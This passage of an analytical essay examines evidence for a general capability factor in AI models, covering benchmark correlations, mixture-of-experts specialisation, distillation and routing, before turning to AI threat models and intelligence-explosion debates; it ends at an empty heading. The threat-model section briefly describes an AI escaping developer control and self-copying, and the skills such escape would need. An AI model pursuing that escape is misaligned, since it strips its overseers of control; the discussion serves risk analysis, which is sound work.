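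Newer models are usually trained with more computing power, more data and better methods, so they tend to beat older ones at everything. This can hide a trade-off. Suppose that models A and B in the table came out in 2024, and C and D in 2026. In each year, the model that is better at maths is worse at coding. Subtracting each year's average from the scores changes the correlation between maths and coding from 0.6 to −1.

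The capacity argument is about what a model can do with a fixed budget, so correlations across several years of progress hardly test it. Epoch AI warns of this problem in its own figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and Claude Opus 4.5 would outscore GPT-2 XL on almost any test.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tried to remove the effect of time from the correlations between benchmarks. Nineteen models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, two levels of maths, programming and graduate-level science. For each benchmark, the paper fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations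 remained positive.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made a similar adjustment for release date with more recent models. The data came from a July 2026 leaderboard and covered 96 configurations of 89 models, since some models appeared at several levels of reasoning effort. Before the adjustment, all the correlations between the 12 benchmarks were positive and averaged 0.79. The adjustment reduced the first factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so it is unclear how much of the general factor is due to release date.

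In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns (2025) controlled for model size instead, which is closer to what the capacity argument requires. Kearns estimated how scores on each of 19 reasoning and language tasks rise with the number of parameters, and subtracted that effect. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The correlations for a few pairs became slightly negative, but most stayed positive.

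None of these adjustments holds everything constant. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much text they were trained on, and a laboratory with better data or engineers may produce a model that is better in every subject than those its rivals release in the same month. Training compute would be a better measure of budget, but developers often keep it secret. Zhu had figures for only 58 models, and adjusting for compute as well as date didn't reduce the general factor further.

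The remaining positive correlations therefore don't rule out a trade-off between strengths in different areas. Even with a strict trade-off between two tests, their correlation would be 0.71 if differences in overall quality made up about 85% of the variation in scores. But the adjusted figures do show that any trade-off is small compared with the differences in quality between models of the same age or size. Experiments that train models on more or fewer tasks measure the trade-off directly, and the multilingual ones found a real trade-off that a larger model could offset fairly easily.

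### What a single score leaves out

How much information does a single overall score lose? Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each of 179 models one number for ability, C, and each of 38 benchmarks one number for difficulty, D. They predicted every score with the formula

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation.

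Some of the prediction errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a test of repairing software and worse than predicted on a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the photograph test, and at least one did worse than predicted on the software test.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for patterns in models' benchmark scores. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and all its weights were positive. The second was barely larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, but poor at understanding video and at very hard maths. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of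 Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

"Poor" here is relative to a model's overall level, so a strong model can be high on the second component and still be better at maths than most weaker models. The weakness may also be temporary. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), recent Claude models were still unusually good at software, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general level in maths. This looks more like a choice of priorities, because if skill at software had been causing the weakness in maths, Anthropic should have found it hard to fix the weakness without losing the skill.

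*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) also found signs of different priorities among laboratories. Across 34 models from 10 laboratories, scores on software repair and graduate-level science had a correlation of 0.72. But the slope of the relationship ranged from 0.23 for DeepSeek to 1.15 for Google, and DeepSeek shifted its emphasis from reasoning to code.

### Is the general factor getting weaker?

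Krakauer argues that models are becoming more specialised. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation on the five benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released between April and September 2024. Among models released after that, it accounted for 64% of the variation on a set of four benchmarks. Krakauer attributes the change to laboratories that had all been training larger models on more data, and then began to diverge as some added long chains of reasoning, tools or extra training on code.

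That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The first two figures come from seven models each, and the last from only four. Krakauer says progress over time can't explain the fall, because each period was short. But the first period lasted thirteen months and the second only six, so models in the first had more time to improve at everything together. Scores were also closer to the maximum in the second period, which leaves less variation for the tests to share. In every period with enough models to test, the second component was no larger than chance would produce.

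Krakauer also reports what looks like direct evidence of trade-offs. After removing the general component from the five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and concluded that beneath the general factor, "knowledge trades off against code", and school arithmetic against competition maths.

Most of this negative average comes from the arithmetic. The general component gives the five tests almost equal weight, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero. A model that is above its own average on some tests has to be below it on others. Suppose that K remainders always add up to zero, each has variance v, and each pair has covariance c. The variance of their sum is then

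Kv + K(K − 1)c = 0,

which makes the average correlation, c/v, equal to −1/(K − 1). For five tests that is −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found. The same calculation would give about the same average for models that had never given up anything.

The pattern among the remainders is more informative than their average. Competition maths correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic correlated with programming (0.53). Models seem to have recognisable profiles of strengths and weaknesses, but this doesn't show that one skill came at another's expense.

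### How many abilities are there?

Studies disagree about how many dimensions AI ability has. Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor plus a weaker one for knowledge and reading, while Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to the changing set of AI systems that researchers test.

The number of large factors also depends on the method. Kearns reports that a standard analysis gave one dominant factor with 72% of the common variation, while a model that allowed for size gave two large ones with 41% and 36%. Most of this difference seems to come from the second analysis also rescaling the scores, since rescaling them without allowing for size gave almost the same split (41% and 37%). The difference is therefore weak evidence that the dominant factor was mostly size.

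Zhu examined whether tests of economically useful work measure something that academic tests miss. Four of the 12 benchmarks tested such work, including GDPval, which uses tasks from paid professions. These four didn't form a separate factor under a rule Zhu had fixed in advance. Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The extra factors gave a similar advantage on most of the academic benchmarks, but the advantage reversed with a different type of prediction method. A single score therefore captures most, and possibly nearly all, of what these tests measure.

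The strongest evidence against a single dimension comes from agent benchmarks. *Messier* (2026) compares the rankings of more than 160 models on sets of 9 to 28 of them. The first component accounted for only 25.0–33.5% of the variation, and reaching 80% took four to eight components. If the benchmarks were all equally correlated, shares that low would imply correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.3. Someone choosing a model for one agent task would learn fairly little from its results on a benchmark that tests another.

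Weak correlations do not show a trade-off, which would make the correlations negative. Agent scores also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools, and tests of the same skill can disagree. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) compares seven recent models on two programming benchmarks. Four of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored within 0.9 points of each other on one benchmark but were spread over 34.8 points on the other. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the four, came third on the first benchmark and sixth on the second. Both benchmarks test programming, so these results do not show a trade-off between different skills. The benchmarks use different tasks, software and scoring rules, and these matter more when the models are close in ability.

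### One ability or many investments

Epoch AI's article on Claude offers two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability controls performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent and developers have to work on each separately, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all the abilities.

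Both explanations predict positive correlations, so the correlations aren't evidence for either one over the other. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding didn't make Claude exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to buy if every skill came from the same source. Evidence for the other explanation is that training on one skill sometimes improves another. In *To Mix or To Merge*, for example, practice at following instructions improved a model's maths.

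To find out, researchers could test models on an unusual skill that nobody had trained them in and see whether the scores followed the general factor. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

A contingent world would support part of the sceptic's case. Success at law and programming would give little reason to expect success at plumbing, and each new skill would need its own data and money. But this wouldn't show that one model can't have all of those skills, since developers could keep adding them for as long as they could pay for the work.

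### Ability unlike the human kind

A general factor describes how models differ from each other, so it can't reveal a weakness they all share. If every coding score in the invented table were 15 points lower, all four models would be worse at coding, but the correlations would stay the same. To find shared weaknesses, researchers have to compare models with something else, usually people.

People and AI models have very different strengths and weaknesses. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. A single scale of ability can't account for both patterns. An index that scores people and models on four separate abilities put the best models of August 2026 above human experts in scientific knowledge, about level with skilled generalists in agent work, and below experts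 in abstract puzzles. The index relies on strong assumptions because only 6% of the possible scores were available.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to keep combining superhuman skill with mistakes few people would make, because its design and history are so unlike ours. They call it "strange intelligence" for this reason. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are a great many of both and no neutral way to weight them, so two reasonable weightings could rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

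They conclude that a bizarre mistake, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't show that people lack it. They also conclude that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a system has the wide abilities that usually go with such a score in people.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that any overall score depends on a choice of weights, but how much the choice matters depends on how strongly scores on different tests are correlated. When one model beats another on nearly every test, almost any weighting ranks them the same way. A single score is therefore reasonable for comparing general models on familiar benchmarks, though it works poorly for comparing a model with a person.

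Haznitrama and colleagues measured the mismatch with tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. People struggled mainly with remembering their earlier moves, and scored 0.98 out of 1 when they had a written record. Several models scored close to zero on a hard version shown as a picture, even with the record. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the picture came with a text description that added no information, so its main difficulty was working from the picture.

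Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which versions of the tests people and models found hardest. Eight of the ten models showed no agreement with people or tended to find the opposite versions hard. The other two, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Models may come to find the same versions hard as people do as they improve, but two models and 11 human participants are too few to establish a trend.

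Uneven ability does support part of the sceptic's case. It makes a single threshold for AGI arbitrary, and it means a developer can't assume that a model that does well in tested areas will be competent in untested ones. For example, a model that writes excellent legal arguments may still misread a simple diagram.

A model's weakness in one area doesn't show that its abilities in other areas caused it. The developer may never have trained the model in that skill, or may have lacked good data for it. If breadth caused such weaknesses, fixing one should tend to create others, but so far models have mostly improved in all areas, including on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

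## Specialisation inside and around general systems

When a general model does well at many tasks, sceptics can reply that it has become a collection of specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues point to mixtures of experts, a design they call "a technological acknowledgment" that one uniform set of parameters can't cover everything. Whether they are right depends on what the parts do and why engineers divide models up.

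### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. An ordinary layer contains a feed-forward network, a block of neurons that uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that block with many smaller networks, called experts. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the layer's output as

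y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x),

where x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives to that output.

The router scores every expert for the token, and only the experts with the highest scores run. The weight gᵢ is zero for the rest. Suppose a layer has four experts, the router scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the top two run. A standard formula turns those two scores into weights that add up to 1, giving the first expert e²/(e² + e¹), or 0.73, and the second 0.27. If the first expert outputs (1, 0) and the second outputs (0, 2), the layer's output is (0.73, 0.54). Training adjusts the router and the experts together, and nobody has to assign subjects to the experts.

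Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a current example with downloadable weights. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses about 104 billion of them (3.7%) on each token, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on a Chinese technology news site. Moonshot built it from Kimi K3, which routes each token to 16 of 896 experts, as Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's documentation, lists 93 layers, all but one with experts. Each token in a question about tax therefore passes through 92 routers in turn and nearly 1,500 small networks, rather than going to a tax expert.

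Developers use this design mainly to save money, since using all 2.8 trillion parameters on every token would take about 27 times as much computing. A maths-only model could save money in the same way, so the design's popularity isn't evidence that breadth causes problems. Routing may also reduce interference, which could partly explain why mixtures of experts handled extra languages better in Dag and colleagues' experiments.

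Some common design choices would be odd if engineers wanted each expert to specialise in one subject. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. In its first three layers, a fixed rule picks the experts from the token alone, so "cell" goes to the same experts whether it appears in a biology paper or a prison memoir. Every layer also has one expert that runs on all tokens. Training applies a light penalty when the router uses the experts very unevenly within one piece of text, which discourages it from sending a whole maths paper to a few of them.

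### What the experts specialise in

Researchers have disagreed for years about what the experts in mixture-of-experts models specialise in. Herbst and colleagues cite Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), among others, for the view that experts specialise in broad subjects such as biology or coding. They cite other researchers, including Xue and colleagues (2024), for the view that experts respond mostly to particular tokens or to grammar.

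Herbst and colleagues examined every expert in 14 layers of three models. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it had the largest effect and had a language model describe in one sentence what the expert did. Another language model then used the description to distinguish ten passages where the expert had been active from ten where other experts had been. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1.

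Many of the jobs were very narrow. One expert handled endings of chemical names, such as "-ase". Another closed brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, and a third responded to the names of Iranian provinces and districts. A few looked more like subject specialists, including one for patents and other legal documents. Herbst and colleagues conclude that most experts are specialists in small tasks.

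They also support this with a measurement, which is less convincing than the descriptions. They sorted the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and measured how far each expert's output differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, experts looked far more specialised with 5,000 groups than with 10, but finer groups nearly always make outputs look more different. For example, an expert that only produces "bee" and one that only produces "wasp" look identical if both words are grouped under biology, but completely different if each word has its own group.

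Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, gave six models text of several kinds, including maths, medicine, code, chat and Chinese. They ranked the neurons inside each layer's experts by how much they contributed to the layer's output. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 51–68% of their top 1% of neurons, compared with 8–13% for samples of different kinds and about 1% expected by chance.

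General models therefore contain neurons that specialise in subjects, but these neurons are scattered unevenly across experts that also handle other subjects. When Zhou and colleagues took the top 6.25% of neurons, about 13–23% of experts had an unusually large share of the neurons used for only one kind of text. Those experts held 66–83% of such neurons, and in every model the router sent them more of that kind of text than of others. This fits Herbst and colleagues' findings, since an expert that closes LaTeX brackets will be used more in a maths paper than in a chat.

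Some of the specialisation follows the format of a task more than its subject, a division that people designing a team of specialists would be unlikely to choose. Multiple-choice questions and tasks that needed a written answer shared only 35% of their top neurons, even when both came from the same subject or language. Two samples in the same format shared more than 60%.

### What happens when parts are removed

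If a general model were a bundle of separate specialists, deleting some of its parts should destroy its ability in particular subjects and leave its ability in others intact. Zhou and colleagues took six models and deleted the neurons in their experts that seemed least important across eleven kinds of text. The models kept 91–98% of their original performance after losing a quarter of their experts' neurons, and 61–88% after losing half.

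A published method called REAP deletes whole experts rather than individual neurons. When it removed a quarter of the experts from GLM-4.7-Flash, the model scored 61.6 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 55.4 on a Chinese equivalent. When a version of the neuron-deletion method that weighted each kind of text equally removed a quarter of the neurons, the model scored 69.4 and 68.1. The two methods were within 1.2 points of each other on two coding tests. Removing whole experts therefore lost general knowledge that the model could have kept, probably because it also removed useful neurons.

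A more drastic cut gave the capacity argument some support. Zhou and colleagues deleted half the neurons in the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they used all eleven kinds of text to choose which neurons to keep, the model kept about 91% of its performance on multiple-choice tests but almost lost the ability to program, scoring 0.6 and 4.0 on two coding tests. When they used only the five kinds that require written answers, the coding scores were 63.4 and 66.8, but the model kept only 80% of its multiple-choice performance. Keeping more of one ability in the reduced model meant losing some of the other, though a model trained at the smaller size from the start might have shared its neurons more efficiently.

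### Specialists as a stage in training

Several laboratories now train specialist models as a step towards a general one. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture of experts with 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active. Its developers wanted to avoid a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. They gave one model general training, made separate teachers from it for maths, coding, web search, safety and other areas, and then distilled the teachers into a single student.

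For each token that the student writes, the relevant teacher gives a rating of

log(p_teacher / p_student),

where p_teacher and p_student are the probabilities that the two models gave to the token. If the teacher gave it 60% and the student 30%, the rating is log 2, or +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gave it 10% and the student 40%, the rating is −1.39, and training makes it less likely. The student therefore gets feedback on each step instead of one mark for the whole answer.

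On seven of Xiaomi's twelve tests, the best teacher was a separately trained model:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (maths) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (tool use) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
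| Tau2-Bench Telecom (tool use) | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student beat the best teacher on five of the seven tests. Most margins were under a point, and the student could also learn from whether its final answers were correct, so the wins may come more from extra training than from breadth. In web search, it closed only about a third of the gap. On the other five tests, no teacher was better than the student's starting point. The student improved on three of these and got worse on two, and its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the best teacher's performance in every domain is too strong, but one model did keep most of what the specialists had learned.

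DeepSeek went further and replaced its joint reinforcement learning stage entirely, distilling more than ten teachers into one model instead. *DeepSeek-V4* credits this with avoiding the performance losses that often come from joint training or merging weights. According to *To Mix or To Merge*, the developers of GLM-4.5 also trained in separate domains before combining the results. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as further examples.

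This practice is better evidence for the interference argument than routing is, because laboratories are paying for extra training runs to avoid a problem they have seen. But they discard the specialists and release the generalist. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes each specialist as "neither balanced nor deployable alone". Xiaomi suggests using the finished student to make the next round of teachers, in which case much of the specialists' ability would come from a generalist.

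Separate training isn't necessary, either. Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro with joint reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. 问舟 reports that on Agent Arena, which scores models on real users' tasks, the model ranked first among those with downloadable weights and thirteenth overall. Kimi is much larger than DeepSeek's model, so its rank doesn't show that joint training works better. In *To Mix or To Merge*'s controlled comparison, joint training and distillation scored within half a point of each other.

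### Routing between models

A service can also divide work among whole models. DeepSeek offers V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, and V4-Pro, with 49 billion. Flash reasons about as well as Pro when given more time, but it has less knowledge and performs worse on the hardest agent tasks. If a service sent four-fifths of its tokens to Flash and the rest to Pro, it would use an average of about 20 billion active parameters per token, compared with 49 billion for Pro alone. Both models are generalists, so a router would assign work more by difficulty than by subject.

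Anthropic uses routing for safety. It launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for possible misuse in requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Claude Opus 4.8 answers the requests they catch, according to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*. Anthropic said this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. Although the classifiers are specialists, Opus 4.8 is another general model, less capable than Fable 5.

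A general model is sometimes more efficient than a specialised one, even for narrow tasks. Chatbots usually rely on a separate small model for side jobs, such as deciding whether a question needs a web search or giving the conversation a title. DeepSeek gave these jobs to its large model, V4. The large model has already processed the conversation and can reuse that work, while a small model would have to process it from the start.

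### Tools and teams of agents

To use a tool, a model writes a structured request that names the tool and its inputs. Ordinary software runs the request and adds the result to the text the model is reading. When the tool is a chess engine, the sceptics have a point, since a specialised program does the hard part. But many tools are more general. Xiaomi trained its coding agent with only three: one to run commands, one to edit text and one to finish the job. An agent could use the same three to sort out a company's accounts, and the knowledge of how to use them for that has to come from the model.

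Teams of agents divide a job by role. The software company Arcade.dev describes a lead agent, running on Claude Fable 5, that starts one sub-agent to search for documentation and another to check code. If both are copies of the same model, they differ only in their instructions, their tools and what they have read so far, and either could do the other's job. DeepSeek similarly used the same network in training to write answers and to grade them. Dividing roles this way shows that splitting up a large job helps, but the models doing the work are still generalists.

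### Making the claim testable

The design of current systems supports a modest version of the sceptics' claim, that a broad system usually needs some internal division of labour to run at a reasonable cost. It doesn't show that a single system can't be broad. Someone can ask Kimi about a tax form and then about a Python error, using the same model for both, without needing to know which of its experts ran.

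The stronger claim is that a generalist can match specialists only if it develops specialised parts internally. This is untestable if any internal division of labour counts, because nearly every trained network has some. Even AlphaFold 2, itself a specialist, has separate parts for tracking pairs of amino acids and for placing them in space.

Researchers could fix this by saying in advance how a bundle of specialists would perform. For example, they could cut out the neurons that a model relies on for law, then test those neurons and the rest of the model separately. If the model is a bundle, those neurons alone should do as well at law as the whole model, and the rest should be worse only at law. If the neurons do worse at law on their own, or the rest of the model also gets worse at history and programming, the model's breadth depends on parts used for several subjects.

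Researchers could also test whether routing is useful because general models cover many subjects. They would train pairs of models with the same number of total and active parameters and the same text. One model in each pair would have a learned router, while the other would use a fixed rule to choose experts from the token alone, as in DeepSeek-V4's first three layers. They would compare the pairs on one subject, on ten and on a hundred, with the same amount of text per subject. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, the learned router's advantage should grow with the number of subjects. If the advantage is just as large with one subject, routing is a good way to use parameters regardless of breadth, and its success in general models would not be evidence that generality fails.

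## What the record means for AI threat models

A threat model describes how AI could cause serious harm and what capabilities it would need. In one common example, a person with little training uses a chatbot to make a biological weapon. In another, an AI system escapes its developer's control, copies itself to other computers and pursues its own aims. Goldfeder and colleagues place AGI at the centre of both fears and hopes about AI, which suggests that the fears would weaken if the concept were flawed. Whether they would depends on the assumptions behind each threat model. Common assumptions are that one system will have several dangerous skills, that AI will speed up AI research, or that general training will produce dangerous abilities as by-products. People who want to prevent such harm often assume that narrow systems are safe.

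### Many dangerous skills in one system

To escape human control and stay free of it, an AI system might need to find security flaws, earn money, persuade people and plan months ahead. If limited capacity and interference between skills caused large losses, a system that learned all of these skills would be bad at each of them. Most measured losses were small, both for models that learned extra languages and for models that trained in several domains at once. Combining maths with open-ended chat did more damage, so hacking might be harder to combine with persuasion than with chemistry. Even for maths and chat, a better training method recovered most of the loss.

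Companies and governments already test single models for several kinds of danger. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses how much the model could help with hacking, manipulating people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also assesses the risk that people will lose control of the model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems, in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology.

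Testing a model for a skill doesn't show that it has the skill, and general models are much better at some things than others. This unevenness matters most in plans with many steps. Suppose an attack takes five steps and a generalist succeeds at each one 90% of the time. The whole attack then works 59% of the time. If the generalist has a weak spot and succeeds at one step only 5% of the time, that falls to about 3%. Five specialists that each succeed 95% of the time would complete the attack 77% of the time if they worked together perfectly. If each of the four handovers between them fails 10% of the time, that falls to 51%, which is lower than for the generalist without a weak spot. These numbers are invented, but they show why a generalist can be the bigger threat even when a specialist beats it at every step.

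The most detailed alternative to the single all-purpose system comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which general intelligence could take the form of many AI services, each with a bounded task. Its main example is translation. A translation service takes in one text, returns another and stops. It might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry to translate well. But developers would optimise it for quality and efficiency, so it would focus on translating and have no reason to make plans about the world.

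In Drexler's model, developing a service is itself a service, separate from using one. A customer who wants something new describes it to development systems, which interpret the request, suggest designs, and build and test a product. The product stays fixed while people use it, so testers can examine it thoroughly before release. Together, these systems and their products can eventually provide any service customers ask for, yet none of them has to be an agent that has open-ended goals and rewrites itself. Drexler argued that such an agent would be harder to build and would offer customers almost nothing extra.

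He also accepted a mild form of the capacity argument. He wrote that a general learning method makes it possible to learn any particular skill, but that limits on time, information and resources prevent any system from being competent at everything. That claim is consistent with the multilingual experiments, and it is much weaker than the claim that breadth makes a system bad at each task.

One objection is that AI services can be dangerous without having goals. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, thought services might be safer and easier to control than agents but worried about what malicious people would do with them. Drexler agreed, and warned that services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build.

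Another objection is that someone can combine the separate services. Drexler expected some services to coordinate others, and a coordinator that can plan a product launch by calling on a dozen services could probably plan a fraud the same way. Splitting the skills between systems does hinder an attacker, because handovers can fail and each provider has a chance to refuse, but these obstacles exist whether or not general intelligence is possible.

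The technology has also developed differently from how Drexler described it. He was right that companies would sell AI as services and that most products would not learn while in use. But he expected complex services to combine more specialised ones, and one language model now translates, writes programs and answers medical questions. A translator that knows chemistry is safe only while nobody can use it for chemistry, and a chatbot's user can do that by typing a sentence. Developers can still restrict which tasks a model performs, but its knowledge is no longer limited to those tasks. The premise that one system can combine many dangerous skills is therefore well supported, though a particular system may lack a skill that a particular plan requires.

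### The argument over an intelligence explosion

Some threat models become much more alarming if AI speeds up the research that produces its successors, because people would have less time to notice problems and fix them. Chollet's 2017 essay mainly attacked the extreme version of this idea, the intelligence explosion. He used the no-free-lunch theorem as one step, but most of his case doesn't depend on it. Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI addressed the other steps one at a time.

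Chollet argued that a mind develops only through its body, its surroundings and its culture, so improving the brain alone would achieve little. Yudkowsky accepted that any learner needs some experience but said it might not need much. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in three days by playing against itself and became far better than any human player.

Chollet also pointed out that exceptionally intelligent people don't have exceptional power over the world. According to Yudkowsky, this shows only that human brains are very similar. By the same reasoning, one could conclude that humans will never reach the Moon because the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

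Chollet's third argument was that civilisation, not individuals, designs AI. He claimed that no person could build a mind better than their own, and he expected the same to be true of an AI. Yudkowsky answered that groups of people are inefficient, citing a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together online. A faster mind with direct access to its own tools might need far less help than a human researcher.

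Chollet said that science already improves itself, since better tools lead to better science, yet it advances at a steady pace because some part of the process always becomes a bottleneck. Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time because people look for ways round bottlenecks and often find them. He broadly agreed that recent science has advanced at a steady rate, but blamed human institutions. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who agreed with parts of Chollet's essay, thought instead that science had been accelerating because scientists use each advance to make more.

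Yudkowsky's replies refute the claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible. They don't show that one will happen, and he said he was assessing only Chollet's arguments. AlphaGo Zero is also a very favourable example for his side, because a computer can play millions of games of Go cheaply and knows for certain who won each one. An experiment in AI research, by contrast, can take weeks and cost millions of dollars.

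A simple model shows why the existence of a feedback loop can't settle the dispute. Let A be the level of AI ability, starting at 1, and suppose that it improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^r,

where r measures how much ability helps with further progress, after allowing for the fact that the remaining improvements get harder to find. If r is 0, ability has no effect on the pace and reaches 5 after four units of time. If r is 0.5, it reaches 9, and if r is 1, it grows exponentially and reaches about 55. If r is 1.5, the formula gives infinite ability after only two units of time, which means that something the formula leaves out, such as a shortage of chips, would have to slow progress first. AI improves itself in the last three cases, but only the last is an explosion. Chollet was in effect arguing that r is close to 0 and Yudkowsky that it could easily be 1 or more. No theorem about learning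 gives its value.

Philosophers have also criticised the case for an intelligence explosion without denying that general intelligence exists. Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that a great deal of skilled effort would go into improving AI. David Thorstad objects that many of Bostrom's examples just describe AI improving quickly or restate the conclusion, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*. This is a better objection than the no-free-lunch theorem because it can be tested by measurement.

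### Evidence from the laboratories

Drexler thought that AI research would speed up without any system improving itself. Developers would automate one research task after another, and the improved technology would help automate the rest. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop about the automation of AI research. Some observers see the growing use of AI in research as the start of full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software.

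In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, arguing that their companies were close to fully automating it. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* examined their argument and found evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but much less understanding of how far automation would accelerate AI's capabilities.

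Google's October 2026 report is the most direct evidence on that point. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reports that the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

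It may seem odd that AI could write most of the code and barely affect the pace. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s).

If coding takes up 40% of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes about 1.6 times faster. Even instant coding would raise that to only 1.7. Yudkowsky guessed in 2017 that making researchers' brains a thousand times faster might speed up AI progress fiftyfold. By the same arithmetic, that would require speeding up about 98% of the work. Chollet was right that bottlenecks limit the overall speedup, but each one does so only until somebody automates it.

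Six weeks after the Google report, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) as the laboratory's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, meaning AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. His remark doesn't necessarily contradict the report, since AI can help with much of the work while people still do the slowest parts. The pace might also have changed since. But the report's finding rests on measurements, while his claim comes from an interview about product releases, and more frequent releases don't necessarily mean that models are improving faster.

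### Does AI research need general intelligence?

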